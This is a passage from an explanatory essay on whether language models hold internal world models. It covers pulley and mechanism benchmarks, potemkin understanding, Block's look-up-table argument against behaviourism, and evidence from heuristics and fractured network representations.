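Study 2 removed the usefulness of counting. Each of 30 working systems appeared beside a jumble with the same number of pulleys, weights and lines of code, and the models had to say which had the greater advantage. The prompt did not mention that one of them was broken. The models chose the working system 80.7% of the time on average. Their mean F1 was 0.80. (F1 combines the share of a model's choices that are right with the share of the cases it finds, and guessing between two equally common options gives about 0.5.)

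Claude 3 Opus did best, with 92.0%, but this figure slightly overstates its performance because the working system was on the right in 110 of the 150 trials. The published scores imply that Claude was correct in 98% of those trials and 75% of the other 40. Weighting the two sides equally gives 87%.

The explanations were often false even when the choice was right. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

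Study 3 used tidy broken systems, because a model that knows nothing about forces could still reject a jumble for looking wrong. The parts were still connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. The study tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus because the other versions were no longer available. Their accuracy averaged 50.8%, and GPT-4o's F1 was 0.46. GPT-4o's accuracy of 55.3% was just above chance by the usual statistical standard. But a model that can tell a pair apart should do so whichever side the working system is on, and GPT-4o's scores on mirrored versions of the same pair showed no such agreement.

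The three results together are more informative than any one of them, because different processes predict different combinations.

| Process | Study 1 estimates | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pulleys | Follow the count | About 50% | About 50% |
| Counting, and preferring orderly layouts | Follow the count | Well above 50% | About 50% |
| Tracing force through the rope | Follow the true advantage | Near 100% | Near 100% |
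| Observed | Mostly follow the count | 81% | 51% |

### Whether a partial world model follows

Robertson and Wolff infer that the language models probably had an approximate internal model of the systems. They think the language models picked out the relevant parts in Study 1 and registered how they were arranged in Study 2, but could not represent the connections precisely enough for Study 3. They call the findings "compatible" with internal world models, and accept that answers alone cannot establish whether the language models have them.

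The results are compatible with a world model, but that is a weak claim because counting combined with a preference for orderly layouts predicts the same results. This combination requires the network to have some information about which parts belong to the system and where they are. It does not require a world model, because the network could count parts and prefer orderly layouts without representing whether the rope lifts the weight, which it would need to work out the mechanical advantage.

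The false explanations don't support the claim that the models have a world model either. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had knowledge that influenced their choices without appearing in their text, but a preference for tidy coordinates would have the same effect.

The failure in Study 3 has its own alternative explanations. Following a rope through a long list of coordinates is hard, and most people would have to draw the system first. The researchers gave the task to no human participants. They also asked which system would move the block with less force, which implies that both would move it. Describing the connections in words would show whether the models had failed at reading the diagram or at the mechanics.

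### Newer models on mechanisms

The pulley experiments used models released in 2023 and 2024, so their scores say little about current ones. Tests of other mechanisms show large improvements and some familiar kinds of failure. (Pulleys may not even be the hardest case. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested 26 models that accept images on six kinds of mechanical problem, including pulleys, and found them weakest on gears and liquids.)

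*MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) describes 18 electrical, thermal and moving mechanisms in text, along with the laws governing their parts. It asks 1,120 questions about what could or must happen next, and accepts only exact answers. GPT-5.5 got 60.9% right, o3 32.2% and GPT-4.1 5.2%. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the simplest quarter of the questions to 38.0% on the most complex, and the length of the questions and answers did not explain the decline.

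A model's accuracy can fall as problems require more steps even if it reasons correctly and only occasionally slips. With a slip in 1% of its steps, it would complete 27 steps without error 76% of the time and 96 steps 38% of the time. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut that works only on easy cases. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to check whether the wrong answers contain isolated slips or the same mistaken rule repeatedly.

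In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 to design 46 devices, such as clamps, winches and alarm clocks, and tested the designs in a physics simulator. At least one model succeeded on 34 of them. Fable 5.1, the strongest, solved five of the 15 most complex. All four models did worst on devices that depended on contact between parts, including friction, locking and release.

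Zhang and colleagues note that a design can look plausible and still fail to transmit a load. The older models in Study 3 failed to make this distinction, but the newer ones often made it with help. Astra solved 22 tasks when it received detailed test results and could revise its design, but only 8 under a simpler procedure. Its successes therefore reflect both information about mechanisms already in the network and feedback from the simulator.

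Errors are easiest to interpret when the right and wrong rules give different numbers. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to apply invented laws under which quantities decay exponentially. No model passed all the checks in any of its five trials. Typically, a model stated the new law correctly but then calculated with ordinary physics, most often by assuming that the decaying quantity was energy.

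Suppose that an object's speed falls by 10% each second. If it is moving at 10 metres per second, it should slow to 9 after one second. A model that applies the 10% to the object's kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the speed, will answer 9.49. This error shows which law the model used, and that a model can state a rule without using it.

### Why a short test can suit people and not models

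People normally assume that someone who can solve one stacking problem can solve a similar one. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports that GPT-4 explained how to put a laptop on nine eggs but did poorly when the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell tried the question with a marshmallow, a toothpick, a full glass of water and a bowl of pudding. GPT-4 suggested standing the toothpick in the pudding, sticking the marshmallow on it and balancing the glass on top, and warned that the stack might be unstable.

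In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this contrast into a formal argument about tests. An exam covers a tiny part of its subject, yet it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way, so a question about the definition is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

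Let X be the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that marks each member of X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people may have, and F_l the set that language models may have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S, drawn from X, such that for every f in F_h,

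if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all of these questions correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades supposedly built to look like real settlements.

The pulley systems described earlier give a small example. Suppose everyone who misunderstands pulleys takes the mechanical advantage to be the number of pulleys. The three-pulley system is then a keystone by itself, because anyone who answers 2 has not just counted the pulleys and so must understand them. A model that answers 2 to every pulley question also passes, but it will be wrong about the single pulley.

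Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that the interpretations a model may have are the same as those people may have. The definition supports a slightly weaker condition, that every interpretation a model may have is also one that people may have. The test would still be valid for a model with fewer kinds of misunderstanding than people.

### Measuring the gap

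The researchers measured potemkins in two ways, using concepts from outside physics. The first treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it did not rhyme.

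The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When their definitions were correct, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples. The published rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

The second procedure needs no answer key because it checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In its simplest form, a model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, and a separate session of the same model judges which it is. The score is again twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning the two sessions disagreed 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and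 0.04.

A longer version started from exam questions that the model had answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, wrote other answers with a subtle error, and then graded both kinds of answer. The average score was 0.62, which means that about 31% of grades were not the expected ones. o3-mini, which had been almost perfectly consistent about its own examples, scored 0.66.

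Self-contradiction is a different kind of evidence from ordinary error, because a model with one mistaken interpretation should still give consistent answers. When GPT-4o rejected its own examples, it was not applying any single interpretation f, right or wrong. The formal argument fits this case poorly, because it describes each model by one such function. Describing an inconsistent model would require a probability for each answer.

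### Criticism and replies

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The critic also complained that nobody had given the tasks to people for comparison, and that doubling the rates made them look worse. (The post goes too far in undoing this, because it halves the writing and editing rates as well, which the researchers had not doubled.)

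Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further classifications all right, but this is a strict standard, since a model with 95% accuracy would meet it only 60% of the time. They also published examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they selected these examples, so the examples cannot show how often people would fail.

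Even people who understand the concepts seem likely to fail some of the tasks. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of their writing tasks in game theory. In one type of task, they had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Sometimes the numbers also all had to be different. A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt.

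The researchers describe the result of the longer self-grading test as a lower bound on potemkins, reasoning that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading. But a careless slip or a missed subtle error also produces disagreement, so the test puts a lower bound on mistakes, only some of which are misunderstandings.

The formal argument still holds despite these criticisms because it is conditional. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a good exam for people may be a bad one for models. How large the difference is remains uncertain. The critic thought that people would probably fail less often than the models did. In a related finding, Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports that GPT-4 and other models frequently could not answer questions about text or images that AI had generated.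 Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox, because people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

### Human errors

Human physical intuition also relies on heuristics. Many adults expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, and more than a quarter of the people asked about the car wash chose to walk. If using a heuristic showed that a system lacked a world model, these people would lack one too. Comparisons between people and models therefore have to examine which mistakes each makes and where.

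*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with coloured-grid puzzles. A solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers took thousands of wrong answers from people and from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each wrong answer, they had a language model make small edits to a program that solved the puzzle, and kept any edited program that reproduced the answer exactly.

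The resulting programs suggest that people and models make similar errors. Both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one, and some of those rules fitted only part of the evidence. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the odd shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape, which was correct in the first two examples but not in the third. Relying on the wrong feature like this was the most common error for people (45%) and for the models (43% to 64%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did).

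People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between puzzle difficulty for people and for a model was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. A test designed around common human mistakes will therefore miss many of the mistakes a model would make.

This evidence is limited because the edited programs reproduced only about half of the human errors and a slightly larger share of the models' errors, and the remaining human and model errors may be less alike. The difference in difficulty may also partly reflect the format, since GPT-OSS-120B accepts only text and has to read a coloured picture as a list of symbols.

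*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, covering 50 models and 258 psychology experiments. It measures how much of the variation in people's average answers a model's answers account for. The best model reached 59% for experiments in text and 43% for video, compared with 93% and 92% for agreement between groups of people. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, at 33% for images and 24% for video. The mismatch does not seem to arise because the model is more accurate than people. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a gap too small to show which was more accurate. The physical tasks often used complex moving scenes, so some of the mismatch probably comes from vision.

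A network's distinctive pattern of errors can change with how much it reasons. LeGris and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, with the same weights, at three settings for how much reasoning it did before answering. Its accuracy was 25% at the lowest setting, 51% at the middle one and 72% at the highest. The programs that reproduced its errors were 29%, 23% and 19% shorter than comparison programs, respectively, which suggests that the model oversimplified less when it reasoned for longer. An experimenter who had seen only the lowest setting would have underestimated what the model could do.

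## Can any amount of behaviour settle what happens inside?

More testing would correct many of the misjudgements described so far. Running GPT-OSS-120B at a higher reasoning setting shows that it can do better, and a question about buying a gift card shows whether a model merely prefers driving. But there are two reasons a model's answers may not show how it produced them, and more testing helps with only one.

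Testers ask only some of the possible questions, so two models might give the same answers on every scenario in CORE-100 and differ on the next one somebody writes. Asking more questions reduces this problem.

Two processes might also give the same answer to every possible question. For an ideal, frictionless pulley system, one program could calculate the mechanical advantage by adding up the tensions in the ropes that hold the weight. Another could divide the distance the rope moves by the distance the weight rises. Conservation of energy guarantees that both programs give the same number for every such system, so a tester could try every system and still not know which program was running.

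Statistics can make the problem of unasked questions very small. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, credits a system with a general ability if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible lines of questioning. A tester draws k of these at random and passes the system if it handles more than three-quarters of them. A system that lacks the ability then passes with a probability below

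e^(−k/16),

which for 1,000 draws is less than 1 in 10²⁷. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and a stricter one only requires more draws. The harder condition to meet is that the tester must draw at random from all possible questions, whereas people who write tests of physical understanding choose questions that occur to them.

### Improving the behaviourist definition

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) contains the best-known argument about processes that always produce the same behaviour. It argues against a behaviourist definition of intelligence, which mentions only what a system does or would do. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

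Block makes the definition as strong as possible before attacking it. He starts with the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If intelligence simply meant passing, the test could never be wrong, and a machine that failed because of a blown fuse would be unintelligent by definition. Block therefore changes the definition from passing the test to having a disposition to pass it, so that one lucky or unlucky result does not determine whether a machine counts as intelligent.

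The judge is another weakness, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style and are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room to let her talk to it privately. Block removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody can define what makes a reply sensible.

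The last change replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because someone who is paralysed or playing dumb is not disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to do so. Under the revised definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. This includes questions nobody ever asks, so the definition cannot fail merely because a test was too short.

### A machine that looks up its replies

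Block then describes a machine that meets the definition, developing an idea that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched in 1956. Its makers would proceed as follows:

1. They consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To do this, they might imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would respond.
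3. They record these strings and give them to a simple search program.
4. When an interrogator types a sentence, the program finds the strings that begin with it, picks one and types out the next sentence. After the interrogator's reply, it searches for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

This machine would give a good answer when asked how to stack nine eggs, a laptop and a nail, because somebody had written one down. It would also have an answer for twelve eggs, and would pass any minimal-pair test. The table could even include pauses. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attaches to each reply a list of times at which its characters should appear.

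Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". The machine has the capacity described in the definition, so that capacity is not enough for intelligence. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one be intelligent, because they produce their behaviour differently. Block calls this view psychologism.

People already judge chess players in this way. In Block's example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. His play looks brilliant until people learn his method, which he read about in a comic book.

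Under psychologism, a mind can work differently from ours and still be intelligent. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martians process information quite differently from people. Denying that they are intelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of process, such as searching a list of ready-made replies, cannot make behaviour intelligent, and it allows that many other kinds can.

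Block admits he can say little about what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. A counterexample doesn't require a fuller account, but applying psychologism to a language model does, because a language model is neither a table nor a Martian with a long record of scholarship.

### The case for relying on behaviour

Turing's position is easy to defend. As Philosophy Talk's *Beyond the Turing Test* explains it, we decide that other people have minds by talking and listening to them, so we should apply the same standard to machines. We know more about how people arrive at their answers than about how machines do, but we credit people with thought without examining their brains.

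Block's argument may also not apply to Turing at all. Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and fail the test, so he treated passing as sufficient for thought but not necessary. In a 1952 radio broadcast he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was close enough for the purpose. McDermott cites an argument by the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that did well would in fact be thinking, and an imaginary table is no counterexample to that.

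The philosopher Michael Dummett defended a similar view about language. He held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language with as much right as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. The view is attractive because people learn and teach words through what they say and do, and a hidden difference that never affected how anyone used a word could hardly be part of knowing it. Block agrees that very different mechanisms can support the same ability, as his Martian example illustrates, but he denies that just any mechanism can.

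Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than the nature of its internal processes. On this view, the example supports some version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

Some behavioural differences could support this view. The machine cannot reply once the hour is over, and it cannot discuss news that broke after its makers finished their recordings. If it stores only one reply for each point in a conversation, two interrogators who type the same words will get the same conversation, and they could expose the machine by comparing transcripts.

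Block answers some of these objections. The makers could record longer conversations, update them, or imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. Humans cannot keep up a conversation for 500 years either. Block also extends the idea to a robot whose senses can deliver only a finite number of different signals. Its makers could in principle list every sequence of signals it might receive, with a suitable movement for each. Ben-Yami's claim is plausible for the machine that types for an hour. To extend it to the robot, Ben-Yami would have to identify some behaviour that no table could include.

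McDermott questions whether the table is as stupid as a toaster. Suppose an intelligent program contains an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by writing out a repeated step several times in full. If the program only has to run for an hour, a programmer could write out everything this way, preserving its behaviour at each stage, until only a huge list of inputs and replies remained. That list would be Block's table, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence would have disappeared.

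The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a system just because somebody can redescribe it as a table. But a gradual change can still be a large one, just as people go bald without losing one decisive hair. The conversion also has to work out what the original program would have said to every possible input, so all the thinking may have happened before the table was finished. McDermott himself holds that a table written by human actors would merely transmit the actors' thoughts, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a table produced from a program that thinks.

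### Why the table cannot exist, and what follows

The most obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each of the 100 positions can hold any of the 10,000 words, so the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

Shieber estimates that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even with only one bit for each string, the table would fill 10²⁸⁰ universes.

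Most of these strings are gibberish, but the table would be too large to store even without them. English carries roughly five bits of information per word, as if a writer chose each word from 2⁵, or 32, likely options instead of 10,000. That still leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ strings, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, which is about 10³⁰ times the number of bits in the universe.

Physical limits also restrict how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation. Shieber generously raises the universe's storage capacity to 10²⁰⁰ bits and finds that this would cover conversations of about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, because the machine also has to fetch its reply and signals cannot travel faster than light, so much of a universe-sized memory would be too far away to use. A more realistic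 machine, with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre, could manage less than six seconds, or about 19 words, which is barely enough for one stacking question.

These figures make the table physically impossible, but they don't refute the conceptual point. Block had already estimated that an hour of conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is supposed to capture what intelligence is, so it has to classify imaginary machines correctly too. The table would be unintelligent even if the laws of physics allowed someone to build it.

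Shieber grants this and defends a slightly weaker claim. If a system passes enough tests, each lasting at least a minute, it is extremely unlikely to have memorised all its replies, though passing does not logically prove that it works them out. The argument infers what happens inside the system from its behaviour, but it also depends on one outside fact, the limit on how much any physical object can store.

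One could instead write the limit into the definition by requiring that a system's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes psychologism, because it is a condition on internal processing. The measure proposed in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* also depends on facts about the inside of the system, so nobody could calculate it from the replies alone. For a table, it divides the logarithm of the number of entries by the bits needed to store them, which gives the 100-word table a score of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

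Excluding tables still leaves other odd processes, such as a computer Block imagines that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. Unlike the table, it could simulate a year with the same equipment it used for an hour. Block suspects that this computer would only calculate trajectories and would not do the person's thinking, but he admits that the argument for this is incomplete. Intuition is a much weaker guide here than with the table, because this computer does an enormous amount of computation to produce each reply.

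### Language models as look-up tables

No language model could contain Block's table. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold about 2.8 × 10¹² bits. If each word had 32 likely choices, that could store a one-bit reply to every likely string of only about eight words.

A much smaller table could do well on real tests, because testers ask only some of the possible questions and the training text may contain many of the answers. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. Language models have also reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word.

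Millière and Buckner therefore treat Blockhead, as philosophers now call Block's machine, as a null hypothesis, assuming that a model is retrieving stored answers until the evidence shows otherwise. Psychologists who study animals have followed a similar principle, Morgan's Canon, for more than a century. They try to rule out simple explanations such as conditioning before they credit an animal with anything more. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than Blockheads because they can blend learned patterns into new text. They add that going beyond the comparison with Blockhead will require close study of how the models learn and of their internal mechanisms.

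Yetman argues against a looser version of the look-up account, in which training stores pairs of inputs and outputs in the network's weights and the model draws on them with some randomness. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, and a model that works like a look-up table should likewise fail on inputs unlike those in its training. Yetman describes two experiments in which models did not fail on such inputs.

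Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It produced legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. They then trained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, and tested it on games from the whole tree. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time. The network could not have done this by memorising sequences, because many of the test sequences were not in the training data.

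In the other experiment, researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour codes with names, such as the code for orange with the word "orange". They then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. Next, they rotated the colours so that every code got a different name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model scored 36%, even though its training text is unlikely to have contained the rotated pairs. When the researchers shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%. The model was usually wrong even in the rotated version, but the difference between 36% and 13% suggests that it was using the relations between colours.

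A defender of the look-up account could reply that the table allows approximate matches. A translation program that stores *chaton* as the French for "kitten" might also return it for "kitty", because the two English words share several pairs of letters. Yetman answers that the program would have to compare the new word with stored features of old ones, and that these features are plausibly representations. Even if they are, this gives little support to claims that language models represent the physical world, because a state that represents pairs of letters does not represent cats. Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent anything beyond features of text.

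### Why heuristics are the serious rival

If exact look-up fails on new questions and approximate look-up works by comparing features, the serious alternative to a world model is a large set of heuristics. Heuristics can handle new cases and take up little space. Suppose a model decides how low to place an object in a stack by checking 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the object is flat, heavy, fragile or round. A table would need an entry for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A model that gave each feature a weight and added up the weights would need only 20 numbers, and it could also place objects that no one had ever stacked.

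Real networks do use heuristics. Yetman cites a study in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. BERT relied partly on the rule that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. This rule gives the right answer to many common test questions, which helps explain BERT's good scores on them. But by the same rule, "The egg crushed the laptop" follows from "The laptop crushed the egg", and such failures count heavily against the claim that BERT understands language.

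We can't tell whether a model has acquired heuristics or a world model just from how it was trained. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the mistaken idea that a statistical model trained on strings of words cannot be linguistically competent.

However, Jacob Andreas, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, argues that training should favour world models, because representing what produced a text can be more efficient than memorising it. For example, representing the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 as primes helps a network continue the series. Similarly, a network that has to predict many descriptions of physical scenes may benefit from representing causes and effects. But training rewards a network for representing physics only as far as this improves its predictions, and a few good rules about heavy and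 fragile things might provide most of the improvement.

Researchers have had difficulty separating the two with behavioural experiments. Millière and Buckner describe one in which GPT-4 received the code of a text-based game about an everyday task and had to write a new game about a different task, such as building a campfire. The new game ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when GPT-4 could see the error messages and try again. Millière and Buckner call this "very tentative evidence" that the model represents how the objects interact. Their caution is justified, because a game that runs without errors can still get those interactions wrong, for example by letting the player light a fire with wet wood.

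### What answers can exclude

A model's answers rule out any process that would have produced different answers. For example, a minute of sensible replies in unrestricted conversation rules out a lookup table containing a reply to every possible conversation, because the table's size multiplies with each additional word and it would be too large to store.

A set of heuristics can grow much more slowly than the table. In the earlier example, the stability of a tower of cubes depends on the centre of mass at each level. A model might have learned one rule for towers of two cubes and another for towers of three, and would then fail at four. A model that calculated the centre of mass of everything above each level could use the same calculation for any height. A tester can force the list of rules to grow by adding cubes, but each extra cube might require only one new rule, and a network with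 billions of parameters has room for a great many. Training is less likely to produce a longer list, but the list never becomes physically impossible, as the table does.

If several processes would all give the same answers, the answers cannot establish which one a model uses, whether or not one accepts psychologism. A behaviourist could say that a model that correctly answered every possible question about stacking would understand stacking, whatever went on inside it. But the claim that it contains a world model would still need separate evidence, because a world model is by definition an internal representation. Block's table would also answer every one of those questions, without keeping track of how much weight was resting on an egg.

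## Networks that give the same outputs by different means

Nobody could ever build Block's look-up table, but real neural networks can also produce the same outputs in different ways. Some of these networks are small enough for researchers to examine completely.

### Two networks for one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes one pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs three numbers for that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. The picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour across the canvas, a kind of record that nobody could compile for a language model.

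One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and the site made small random changes to the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. The site set no target. Left-right symmetry appeared early among the skull's ancestors, followed by a rough face, and later changes built on both.

To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, the trained network's picture looked the same as the original.

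Because the input is only a position, the activity of every neuron (one of the network's units) can also be shown as an image. The researchers recorded a neuron's activity at each pixel and coloured the pixel red for low activity and blue for high. For example, a neuron that computes a bell-shaped function of x appears as a vertical band down the middle. It responds the same to x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so anything that later neurons calculate from it alone will also be symmetrical.

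In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network uses only 24 distinct patterns, some of which correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The copy has many more patterns, most of them irregular, and their two halves do not match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation a "unified factored representation", because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", because it handles the two sides of the skull separately and mixes features that ought to be independent.

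The researchers then varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the skull and usually made it lopsided. The published figures show selected weights, but the researchers released the results for all of them. These sweeps show what the output depends on, whereas the neuron images show only which patterns are present. For example, if changing one weight widens the mouth on both sides, both sides must depend on that weight.

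The copy might still contain the same orderly parts, with each part spread over so many neurons that it can't be seen in any single neuron or weight. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer's activity along the directions in which it varied most. The patterns looked slightly more orderly, but far less so than those in the Picbreeder network. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which produced recognisable variations in Picbreeder networks but meaningless distortions in the copies. These checks make hidden order unlikely, though they cannot cover every way of redrawing the activity.

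### Differences that appear after further training

If two networks produce the same picture, one might ask why their insides should matter. One answer is that the networks can respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x|, which removes the minus sign from a number, as a simple case. Here are two ways to compute it:

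f(x) = k [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

g(x) = a max(0, x) + b max(0, −x)

When k, a and b are all 1, both formulas give |x| for every input. Now suppose someone trains both on positive numbers only, adjusting just k, a and b, until the slope there is 1.2. Then f(−1) also rises to 1.2, because k controls both sides, while g(−1) stays at 1. Neither result conflicts with the new examples, which included no negative numbers, but only f is still symmetrical.

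Ordinary trained networks tend to have a worse problem than g. Their weights affect both sides in irregular ways, so adjusting one side can damage the other. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on part of their input, first towards a variation, such as a different slope, and then back to the original. They measured how well each network preserved its outputs on the rest of the input. Symmetrical networks built by hand lost much less than networks trained from scratch, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with images. The advantage depended on the new task suiting the network's organisation, and too large a jump in slope could break even a symmetrical network.

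### From the skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations, but the skull experiment is weak evidence for this. The network trained to copy the skull learned only one picture, while a language model is trained on countless examples of common regularities such as addition. They accept that a network trained on trillions of skulls might encode their symmetry once, and that features of modern architectures might also help.

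Later work has found that gradient descent does not always produce disorder, even in small image networks. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw a butterfly while also rewarding it for internal activity that a second network could easily compress. Its picture was nearly identical to one from an ordinarily trained network, but its internal patterns were much more regular. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

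The direct evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues call this "clear evidence" that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums. That claim is too strong, because GPT-3 could have used the same procedure for both and misread one of the numbers in the question about animals. GPT-4 gets both sums right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acquired a single procedure or may still have several that now all work. Its correct answers are consistent with both explanations, just as the picture of the skull is consistent with both networks.

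### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

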